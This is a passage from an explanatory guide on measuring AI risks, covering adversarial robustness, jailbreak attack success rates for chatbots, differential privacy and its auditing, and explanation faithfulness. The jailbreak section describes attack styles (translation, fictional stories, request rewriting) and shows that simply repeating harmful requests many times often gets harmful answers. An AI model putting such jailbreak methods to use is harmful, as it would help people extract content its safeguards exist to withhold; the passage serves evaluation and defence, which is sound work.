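| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (larger photos, 1,000 kinds of thing), ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The losses are approximate because about half the comparisons use a related design rather than an exact match. Among the exact matches, the losses range from 4 to 14 points. Bunzel also calls the model with the extra component the most robust on CIFAR-10, based on the 75.28% it scored before the adaptive attack.

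Whether the loss of ordinary accuracy is worth it depends on how often attacks happen. If every error does equal harm, a defended CIFAR-10 model with the average scores in the first row does less harm than the undefended model only when attackers alter more than about 12% of the images. For the leaderboard's best model the figure is about 1.5%, because it loses little ordinary accuracy. Robustness tests don't measure how many images attackers will alter, so the organisation has to estimate this from its own experience.

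### Faulty attack software

A downloaded version of a well-known attack may be poorly implemented. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, a project that tests the attacks themselves. It compared 102 attacks on nine neural networks, with the same limit on how often each attack could query the network. For each network, the researchers combined the best results from all the attacks, then scored each attack by how close it came to that combined result. They call this score optimality. A score of 100% means that no other attack in the pool did better at any radius.

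APGD, one of the best attacks, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. A developer who used the library with the lower score would have made their model look more robust than it was, without being dishonest. AutoAttack includes two versions of APGD. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details such as how many times the attack restarts from a new point and which measure of error it tries to increase. Other attacks crashed under certain conditions.

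Testers can catch this by first running the software on models with known results. An undefended model's accuracy should fall to about zero at the usual radius, and a model from the leaderboard should score close to its published figure. If either model scores much higher, testers should fix the software before testing new models.

### Testing at many radii

Most leaderboards test each model at a single radius, but a real attacker has no special reason to stop at 8/255. Scionis and colleagues argue for plotting adversarial accuracy against the radius. Their attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. The tester can then use the sizes of the changes they find in the formula at the start of this section to calculate the accuracy at every radius.

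The curves of two models can cross. At the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model beat another by 71.1% to 58.9%, but fell behind when the researchers allowed larger changes. Across all the radii they tried, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking. However, they found only one pair that swapped places beyond the usual ℓ∞ radius, so the best-known leaderboard is less misleading than the ℓ2 figures suggest. At that radius, AutoAttack was also stronger than their own attacks, by an average of 0.2 points on models they had kept aside for testing.

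A curve also makes it easier to reject a bad model early. More testing can only lower a curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest first giving a new model a test that takes little compute, and discarding the model if its curve is already below that of a thoroughly tested model. This saves two-thirds of the computation in their example. But the thoroughly tested model's curve is also an upper bound. A new attack might lower that curve more than the discarded model's, and only a certificate for the thoroughly tested model would rule that out.

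The researchers also condense each curve into one number, the area under it compared with the best result from any model at each point. This avoids choosing a radius but can still hide differences, since two models can have the same area when one is better against small changes and the other against large ones. All their attacks also use gradients, so the results can overstate the robustness of a defence that masks gradients.

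### Attack success rates for language models

Adversarial accuracy is hard to apply to a chatbot. An attacker can reword a request in any way, so there is no natural radius, and a harmful request has no single correct answer to compare with the output. Testers instead try to make the model do something it should refuse, and report the attack success rate. Most published rates are the percentage of harmful goals achieved rather than of individual attempts that succeeded. A tester who gets harmful answers to 30 of 100 harmful requests reports 30%, whether that took 100 attempts or 10,000.

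These rates are often used to rank models or attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many such rankings have little evidence behind them. They set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful:

- Conceptual coherence: the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Nobody would judge a drug by comparing two-year survival among patients who took it with three-year survival among those who didn't.
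- Measurement validity: each rate must be an accurate measurement of the quantity it estimates.

To check either condition, a reader needs to know what counts as a successful attack, what range of harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker could do, including how many times they could try. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code.

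### Repeated attempts

The number of attempts matters so much because small chances add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 99% chance in 100. Two testers could therefore correctly report success rates of 5% and 40% for the same chatbot if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten.

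Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison, which reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack collected 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, while the older attack ended with a single response. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 would include at least one harmful response 98% of the time.

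The researchers then tested two Llama 2 models from 2023 on the same 100 requests as the original study. They collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings, which control how much the models' responses vary. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the responses became more varied.

This can happen because an average doesn't show how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose an attack on one model always succeeds for 20 of 100 requests and never for the other 80. Its success rate is 20% after either one attempt or ten. If every attempt on another model has a 20% chance of success for every request, the rate rises from 20% after one attempt to 89% after ten. Testers therefore have to repeat each request and count the successes, because putting an average single-attempt rate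 into the formula can give the wrong answer.

A sophisticated attack may also work little better than repeating a plain request. In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 special attacks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap is only a rough guide, but a new attack should have to beat simple repetition with the same number of attempts.

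### Errors by the grader and harmless requests

An automated grader usually decides which attacks succeeded. If α is the true success rate, the grader will on average report:

(share of real successes it recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, with a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The counts below, for 100 responses from each system, show how the grader's errors could make the measured success rates differ.

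| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the grader recognises | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Failures that the grader counts as successes | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct judgements by the grader | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe, but the only difference is in how the grader errs. Researchers in another study noticed a similar problem in practice. Their graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Testers should therefore check the grader separately on each system, and can then correct the rates.

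The requests can also be flawed, because some may not be forbidden. The earlier study of 17 attacks used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, and models answered between 31% and 52% of them with no attack. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the companies' policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. The study reported success rates above 80% for political requests on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

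### An October 2026 test of the metric

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these choices matter. The study ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and judged the results in three ways. A keyword check counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. A classifier gave each response a risk score. A larger language model judged whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

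| Grader | Attacks using translation, three models | Attacks using a fictional story, three models | Unaltered requests, one response, Llama 2 | Unaltered requests, 100 responses, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 96.0% | 66.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier | 62.7% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Language model | 2.7% | 37.3% | 0% | 50% |

Translation had the highest success rate of the eight attacks when scored by the keyword check or the classifier, and the lowest when scored by the language model. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword check would count these as successes because they contained no refusal, but they gave the attacker nothing useful. The classifier was sometimes more lenient than the language model and sometimes stricter, as the fictional-story column shows, so no simple adjustment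 would convert one score into the other.

Changing the rules about attempts could also reverse a ranking. On one model, an attack that rewrites requests had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for the fictional-story attack. When the researchers allowed both up to five responses per request, the rates were 16% for the rewriting attack and 66% for the fictional-story attack. They also cut the rewriting attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

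The last two columns are the most worrying for anyone who tests each request once. Llama 2 gave no successful responses when the researchers sent each of the 50 requests once. When they sent each request 100 times, the language-model grader found at least one success for half of the requests, and a person who read the responses informally put the figure at about 42%. The two results are compatible. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success on each attempt, about half would succeed within 100 attempts, but trying each of the 50 requests once would produce no successes about 70% of the time.

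Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment or check their graders against independent human labels, and two of the three models are from 2023. The percentages are therefore poor evidence about current chatbots. But the effects of the grader and the number of attempts are still large enough to take seriously. The researchers recommend reporting how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, alongside the same figures for unaltered requests.

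### What people must judge

A person has to judge whether the test resembles what real attackers do. An attacker can't change the pixels in a street camera's images, but might put a sticker on a sign, which the camera will capture from many angles. NIST's catalogue has a separate metric for this, the share of randomly chosen viewpoints from which the system makes the error the attacker wanted. For the loan program, the standard definition of adversarial accuracy also counts changes that turn a deserved approval into a rejection. Applicants have no reason to make those changes, so the bank can leave them out unless a rival or a careless broker might tamper with the forms.

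The tester must also be sure that the change doesn't alter the right answer. Overstating income on a form doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay, but actually earning 5% more might, so a program that changes its answer in the second case may be working properly.

When testing a bank's chatbot, the number of attempts should match how many an attacker could make. If the bank locks an account after three suspicious messages, a 5% chance of success per attempt gives an attacker about a 14% chance before the lock. But if anyone can open a new account in a minute, the lock hardly matters, and the bank should look at the success rate over hundreds of attempts. The bank's fraud team is more likely than the testers to know which case applies.

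People who understand the harm need to define a successful attack before the test. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but doesn't capture harm. For the debt-advice chatbot, the bank might count an attack as successful only if the response would help someone commit fraud and contains details they could not easily find elsewhere. Two experts should try the definition on the same sample of responses, because if they often disagree, an automated grader has no clear standard to follow.

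For some attacks, testers don't need to measure a success rate. If they find one message that makes the chatbot reveal another customer's debts, the bank should fix the fault straight away, whether the message works 2% or 90% of the time.

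## Measuring privacy with differential-privacy epsilon

An AI system can leak its training data. Someone with access to the bank's loan program might work out that a particular person's application was among the training records (membership inference), or even recover what the application said. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on both kinds of leak. Its main parameter is privacy epsilon, written ε, and a lower value means more privacy.

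### The definition

A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set of outcomes S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- M is a procedure with some randomness in it that turns data into an output, such as a trained model.
- D and D′ are identical except for one record. For example, one contains Maria's loan application and the other doesn't.
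- S is anything an attacker might look for in the output, such as a model that is unusually confident about Maria.
- e^ε is the most by which one record can multiply the probability of any outcome, apart from the allowance δ. The constant e is about 2.718.
- δ (delta) is a small extra probability that the limit on multiplication doesn't cover.

The inequality has to hold in both directions, so it limits how much the probabilities can change whether Maria's record is added or removed. Epsilon is a property of the training method, so nobody can calculate it by inspecting a finished model.

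Delta needs to be tiny. The bank could pick one of its 2,000 applicants at random, publish that person's whole file, and still satisfy the definition with an ε of zero and a δ of about 1 in 2,000, because each person's file has only that chance of being published. A common rule is therefore to keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

### What an attacker can learn

If δ is zero, epsilon limits how much the output can raise an attacker's odds that a given person's record was in the data, to a factor of at most e^ε. An attacker who starts with even odds can therefore end up assigning this a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

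| ε | Largest change in the odds | Most certain an attacker can be, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | × 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | × 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

At an ε of 8, the guarantee still allows an attacker to go from a vague suspicion to near certainty. This upper limit assumes the most detectable record and the best possible attack. Real attackers may not reach it, and most people's records are probably much harder to detect.

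### Noise and repeated releases

The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's 2,000 applicants would not repay, and the bank wants to publish that count. One person can change it by at most one. If the bank adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) with a scale of 1/ε, the count satisfies the definition with a δ of zero. The published count will be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time at an ε of 1, and within 30 at an ε of 0.1. An error of 30 hardly matters for a count of 1,000, but it would make a count of four useless.

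Each release uses up some privacy. If the bank published the same count on 100 days with fresh noise each time, an attacker could average the figures and nearly always recover the exact number. The simplest rule is to add up the epsilons, which gives a total of 100 here. Tighter accounting methods give lower totals for long series of noisy steps, and training a model privately depends on them.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

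Developers normally train a model by stochastic gradient descent. They repeatedly take a batch of examples, calculate how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its errors on them, and make a small adjustment. The standard private version, DP-SGD, changes this as follows:

1. The program picks each training example for the batch at random, with a small probability q.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example. The gradient is the list of numbers that determines how the example would change the parameters.
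3. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. This is called clipping, and it stops any single example from having a large effect.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where the developer chooses σ.
5. It divides the result by the batch size, adjusts the model and starts again.

Accounting software then calculates a total ε from q, σ, δ and the number of steps. Choosing examples at random lowers this total because an attacker doesn't know which steps used Maria's record.

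The noise in step 4 doesn't grow with the batch, so a bigger batch dilutes it. This is why Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without privacy. It also means private training is much harder for a bank with 2,000 records than for one with two million.

### When two epsilons are not comparable

An ε of 2 from one company may be a much weaker guarantee than an ε of 2 from another, usually because they differ in what they count as one record, known as the privacy unit. If the bank protects each loan application with an ε of 2 and Maria has applied four times, the guarantee for Maria as a person may be as weak as an ε of 8. That would raise the cap on an attacker's certainty from 88% to 99.97%.

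The meaning of ε also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Some developers compare datasets with and without one record, while others compare datasets in which one record has replaced another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an ε of 1 under the first definition guarantees only an ε of 2 under the second.

The proof also depends on what the attacker can see. Standard proofs for DP-SGD allow for an attacker who sees the model after every training step. A real attacker may see only the final model, or only its answers, so ε could overstate the true leakage.

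A differential-privacy guarantee may cover only part of a model's training. If a company fine-tunes an ordinary language model on customer records with differential privacy, the guarantee covers those records, but the model may still reproduce personal details from its original training data.

A useful statement from the bank would therefore be something like "Our training satisfies differential privacy with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁸ when all of one customer's applications are added or removed, against an attacker who sees every version of the model."

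### NIST's guidelines and their hazards

In March 2025, NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025; Special Publication 800-226). It uses the term "privacy hazards" for common pitfalls in applying the mathematics. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy does not guarantee this, since it only limits how much one record can change the probability of any given output.

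In the public draft, Near and Darais (2023) illustrate when two guarantees are comparable. Two guarantees are not directly comparable if they have the same ε but different values of δ, or the same ε and δ but different units. Two guarantees with different values of both ε and δ can be comparable if a formula converts one into the other. The draft also covers several problems that a low ε doesn't solve. The table applies these problems to the bank.

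| Problem | How it could arise at the bank | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Other releases from the same data | The bank adds noise to a branch's default count, then prints the exact count in another report | What else has the bank published from these records? |
| Bias | The noise distorts results for small groups more than for large ones | How accurate is the program for each group? |
| Misplaced trust | Staff or contractors see the raw data before anyone adds noise | Who adds the noise, and who sees the data first? |
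| Software errors | A programmer writes the noise generator and gets it wrong | Did the developers use an established library? |
| Theft of the raw data | An intruder copies the application files and doesn't need the model | Who can open the files, and how long does the bank keep them? |

Near and Darais compare writing differential-privacy software to writing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing libraries where possible. They present their guidelines as a first step towards a standard that would prescribe parameter settings.

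### What privacy costs a language model

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 pieces of text in each batch.

The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly two pages, rather than to each person or document. The developers split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Some documents also appeared in the data up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. For a text with seven copies, simply adding up the epsilons gives 14, which is almost no protection. The δ is also less impressive than it looks, because the training data contained about 13 trillion tokens, or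 13 billion sequences, and δ is roughly one divided by the number of sequences, not well below it.

Sinha and McKenna explain that this means the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. Developers want that for the capital of France, but it also applies to a rumour about a private person that has spread to 50 websites. They say that protecting each user would be better where developers know which data belongs to which user.

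The VaultGemma Team compared the model with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of about the same size, and with GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy school science | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA, everyday social situations | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not reported |
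| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma scores 3 to 29 points below Gemma 3 1B, with the largest gap in general knowledge. Private training probably isn't the only cause, because Google built VaultGemma with the data and methods of the older Gemma 2. The benefit of private training showed up in a memorisation test, in which the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. The team found no exact or near copies from VaultGemma, but some from every ordinary Gemma model it tested.

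No larger open model trained privately from scratch appears to have come out by early December 2026. Some newer work concerns fine-tuning, including a June talk by Google's Amer Sinha, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026). In October, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system for learning from data on many people's devices, with privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify.

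Private fine-tuning also reduces accuracy, and the usual metric can fail to show this. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 on AI products and related topics, most of them newer than the model's original training data. The researchers then had the model write articles on those topics, and an automated grader checked each claim against Wikipedia.

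When the model was trained without privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct. The figure fell to 33.8% at an ε of 16 and 31.6% at an ε of 8, though the drop at 16 was not statistically significant. The original model, which was not trained on the articles, scored 32.9%, so private training at an ε of 8 seems to have taught it nothing about these topics. The model made up false details instead of leaving out what it had failed to learn. Human raters also found more unsupported claims in articles from the model trained at an ε of 16 than in those from the model trained without privacy.

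Developers often judge private models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers who report only perplexity can miss a drop in factual accuracy. On a set of science articles, the private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one but got fewer facts right.

Testers should also compare a private model with one that has had the same fine-tuning without privacy, because fine-tuning can itself reduce accuracy. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning a model on medical texts caused most of its loss of accuracy on medical questions, and privacy added to the loss.

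### Auditing a privacy claim

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, but only if the software does what the proof assumes. An audit works from the other side. The auditor attacks the training method and calculates how large ε must be for the attack to have worked as well as it did:

1. The auditor invents an unusual record, called a canary, such as an image with the wrong label.
2. The auditor trains many models with the canary in the data and many without it.
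3. For each model, the auditor measures its error on the canary. A low error suggests that the model has seen the canary before, so the auditor guesses that it was in the data.
4. The auditor counts how often this guess is right for models trained with the canary (the detection rate) and how often it is wrong for models trained without it (the false alarm rate).

By the definition of differential privacy, the detection rate can't exceed e^ε times the false alarm rate, plus δ. Rearranging gives:

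ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false alarm rate)

Suppose the auditor detects the canary in 30% of the runs that include it and raises a false alarm in 5% of the runs that don't. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 6, or about 1.8, which would contradict a developer's claim that ε is 1.

That calculation ignores sampling error. If the rates came from 200 models of each kind, a cautious auditor would use the low end of the confidence interval for detections (about 24%) and the high end for false alarms (about 9%). The lower bound on ε would then drop to about 1.0, which is consistent with the developer's claim. With 2,000 models of each kind, the bound would be about 1.5.

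Small audits can't test weak guarantees. Even if the auditor guessed correctly for all 400 models, the result would show only that ε is at least 4. If the developer claimed an ε of 8 but the true value was 20, the auditor would find nothing wrong.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, point out that many published audits also exaggerate the leakage. The auditors try many cut-offs for the error in step 3 and report the best one, using the same models to choose and test it. When the researchers chose the cut-off on separate models, the bounds for ordinary DP-SGD often shrank to between a third and a tenth of their former size.

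Better attacks can recover some of this. In *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026) start training from parameters chosen to make the model as sensitive as possible to the canary, which is fair because the guarantee has to hold for any starting point. Their results are tighter than those of earlier audits that used only the final model's output.

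### An audited value near zero

Audits give a lower bound on the true ε and proofs give an upper bound, just as attacks and certificates bound adversarial accuracy from opposite sides. In August 2026, Modi and colleagues showed how far apart the bounds on ε can be. They added a filter to DP-SGD that periodically removes the training examples with the largest gradients, since the model is most likely to memorise those. On two sets of small images, the filter removed five examples from each of ten classes after every pass through the data. By the end of training, it had removed 8% of one set and 10% of the other.

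The filter doesn't weaken the proof. It scores each example using only that example and the current model, which is already private. If two datasets differ by one record, they still differ by at most one after the filter has removed the highest scorers from both. The proved ε was 10 with or without the filter, but the audited values were very different:

| Canary | Handwritten digits, no filter | Handwritten digits, filter | CIFAR-10 photos, no filter | CIFAR-10 photos, filter |
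|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image with small adversarial changes | 3.03 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Image with the wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Image built to be unlike the rest | 3.46 | 0 | 2.93 | 0 |

The filter reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of these tests. The audits used the shortcut with the cut-off, which tends to overstate leakage, so the shortcut can't explain the low values.

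Modi and colleagues suggest that the filtered method may be more private than anyone can yet prove, or that current audits may miss leaks that better attacks will expose. They tried and failed to design a canary that would get past the filter. But when they gave the attacker direct control over the gradients of about 1,100 planted records, the filter weakened privacy, and the audited epsilon for the whole group rose from 4.43 to 27.26. A company that calculates its own gradients can rule out that attack.

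The first reading could be right for ordinary attackers, but the bank should still report 10. A canary is an odd record by design, and the filter removes odd records, so the audit mostly shows that a model doesn't remember something it stopped training on. Modi and colleagues propose the audited value as a target for developers. Unless auditors keep inventing new attacks, developers could then lower that value without improving privacy, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes.

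The filter also removes people in minorities at a higher rate. In a test where 5% of the images in each class had an unusual colour, it discarded 21% to 28% of those images and less than 1% of the rest. When only 0.5% had the unusual colour, it discarded all of them. Without the filter, a canary from a minority was easier to detect than one from the majority (1.15 against 0.04). People with unusual records therefore have the most to gain from privacy, but protecting them this way can leave the model with no data about people like them.

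### The May 2026 correction to DP-SGD

The proved value can also be wrong. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found that many proofs cover the noisy total in step 4 of DP-SGD but leave out the division by batch size in step 5. Many programs divide by a number that depends on how many records the dataset contains, so adding Maria's record slightly changes the spread of the noise. Nobody could detect the change from one parameter, but a model may have millions, and an attacker can use all of them to estimate the spread.

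The true guarantee can therefore be weaker than the published one, especially for models with many parameters. In some cases, an attacker who detects a record half the time in a single training step could have a false alarm rate below 20%, although the earlier analysis put it above 40%.

Wang and colleagues also audited four published methods, three of which use Opacus, Meta's widely used library for private training. All four leaked more than the old guarantee allows. The audits used small datasets because thorough audits take too much computation on large ones, so the evidence for large training runs is mainly theoretical. Wang and colleagues' analysis indicates that the difference can still matter for large datasets, although an earlier bug report had suggested that it hardly does. They also derived a new guarantee for the latest version of Opacus they examined.

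Anyone relying on an ε from before May should ask which library and version produced it, and what the program divides by. Dividing by a constant that doesn't depend on the data avoids the problem. VaultGemma's guarantee is probably unaffected, because it applies to pairs of same-sized datasets that differ only in one record, which is blanked out in one of them. Modi and colleagues' method divides by the expected batch size and compares datasets of different sizes, so their proved ε of 10 may need correcting.

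### What epsilon leaves out

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from one person's presence in the data, but not what anyone can infer about that person from other people's data. If the training data show that delivery drivers in one town often default, the loan program may reject a driver who never gave the bank any data. Training the program with an ε of 0.1 would not help that driver. Whether the bank should draw that inference is a question of fairness and consent.

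Epsilon for training also doesn't cover what people tell a system while using it. Suppose a customer tells the bank's debt-advice chatbot that an illness has stopped them working, and the chatbot mentions the illness in a letter that their landlord will read. The training data played no part in this leak. To find such failures, testers have to give the chatbot secrets in realistic conversations and check where it repeats them. People then have to judge whether each disclosure was appropriate, since the same detail may belong in a letter to the customer's doctor.

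### Choosing an acceptable value

The right ε depends on how much a leak would harm people and how much accuracy the noise would remove, so no formula can give it. Revealing that someone once applied for a loan may embarrass them only mildly, but revealing that their record was in a dataset of patients at an HIV clinic discloses their diagnosis, even if the attacker learns nothing else. A clinic should therefore choose a lower ε than a bank and accept a larger loss of accuracy.

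That loss varies a lot between tasks. In Modi and colleagues' tests of ordinary DP-SGD, tightening ε from 10 to 2 reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.6% to 97.4%. On CIFAR-10, the same change cut the accuracy of a similar model from 71% to 33%. Before anyone picks a value of ε, the bank should measure the loss on its own program at several values, and separately for each group of applicants.

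Developers should not choose epsilon alone, because they benefit from an accurate program and don't bear the harm if someone's record leaks. For each value of epsilon, the bank could show customers' representatives the cap on an attacker's certainty and the number of extra wrong rejections. The representatives would probably find "88% certain, and 30 more good applicants turned away" easier to argue about than "ε = 2".

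## Measuring explanations and transparency

Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that missed payments and high debts counted against them. A tester can ask three separate questions about that explanation:

- Faithfulness, also called fidelity: did missed payments and debts really lower the program's score?
- Stability: would a nearly identical applicant get nearly the same explanation?
- Usefulness: does the explanation help the applicant or a loan officer to do anything better?

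Software can score how faithful and stable an explanation is, but only people can show whether it is useful. Doing well on one of these properties doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. For example, a printout of every number in a lending program would be perfectly faithful but useless to a rejected applicant. Telling every rejected applicant that their debts were the reason would often be false, even though the explanation would be perfectly stable.

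### Removing the features that an explanation names

A common test of faithfulness is to remove the features that were supposedly important and measure how much the output changes. The loan program needs a value for every feature, so the tester "removes" one by replacing it with a typical value, such as the average applicant's. Suppose the program gives an applicant a 38% chance of repaying, and the tester replaces one feature at a time.

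| Feature replaced | New chance of repaying | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 55% | 17 points |
| Debts | 47% | 9 points |
| Income | 42% | 4 points |
| Years in current job | 39% | 1 point |

If the effects add together, replacing both missed payments and debts moves the prediction by 26 points. If a second explanation method names income and years in the job instead, replacing those two moves it by 5 points. The six possible pairs of features move it by 15.5 points on average, so the first explanation is much better than picking two features at random, and the second is worse.

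The result depends on the replacement value, which can create an applicant who couldn't exist. If the tester sets income to zero, the applicant earns nothing but still pays $1,500 a month on a mortgage. The program's training data included nobody like that, so its answer may be almost arbitrary. If the prediction fell to 5%, the change would be 33 points instead of 4, and income would appear to matter most. Covering part of a photo with a grey square causes the same problem.

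Testers can reduce the problem of strange inputs by replacing a feature's value with values from real applicants who are otherwise similar, and by reporting results for several kinds of replacement. Retraining the program without the feature avoids strange inputs, but the results then apply to a different program.

Removing a feature can also make it look less important than it is. If the application lists both income and tax paid, the program can still infer income from the tax after the tester replaces the income figure. Someone who knows the data has to decide which features to remove together.

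Another approach is to test an explanation method on a model whose workings the tester already knows. NIST's catalogue lists "feature recall", the share of the features used by a known model that an explanation recovers. An explanation that names every available feature scores 100%, so testers should also count the features it names that the model doesn't use.

### Randomising the model and comparing similar inputs

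An explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model has learned. In a randomisation check, the tester replaces the learned parameters with random numbers, produces the explanations again and measures how strongly the two sets correlate. If the loan program's original explanations correlate at 0.95 with those produced after randomisation, a program that had learned nothing would give almost the same explanations.

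*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, found that some popular methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave similar highlights for trained and randomised models. A low correlation between the two models' explanations rules out this fault but doesn't establish faithfulness, since features picked at random would also differ.

For stability, NIST lists "average sensitivity", the average change in an explanation across similar inputs. Suppose an explanation gives missed payments 60% of the weight, debts 30% and income 10%. For an applicant who earns $100 more, the weights are 50%, 35% and 15%. The differences add up to 20 percentage points, and the tester averages this total over many similar applicants.

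A lower score is better only if the program gives the neighbours similar predictions. If the extra $100 takes the applicant past a cut-off the program has learned, a faithful explanation should change. Testers should therefore compare applicants with nearly the same prediction. Some explanation methods also use random sampling, so it is worth running them twice on the same applicant first.

### Whether explanations help people

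In the standard user study, testers randomly assign people to work with or without explanations, give both groups the same cases and compare their accuracy. The task should resemble the real one, such as predicting what the system will do or spotting its mistakes.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments of this kind with 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model that used a simple formula. Some could see the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

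People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict (p < 0.001). But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box (p = 0.5), although following it would have made them more accurate. The researchers chose the sample size for an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller one.

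Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a large error. The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices showed the same pattern.

The likely cause is information overload. When the researchers pointed out the unusual apartments in the fourth experiment, the disadvantage essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected errors better in the third experiment, where everyone made their own estimates before seeing the model. The bank could likewise ask loan officers to assess an application before showing them the program's result.

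The participants were laypeople and the model was simple, so loan officers using a more complex program might behave differently. But people can struggle to understand even simple models. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and see how the predictions and explanations changed. They then predicted the model's output on new examples only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't help, even with linear models.

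Studies that test whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs need carefully chosen cases. If a model is right 90% of the time, a participant who knows the right answers can predict 90% of its outputs without using the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore balanced the numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong.

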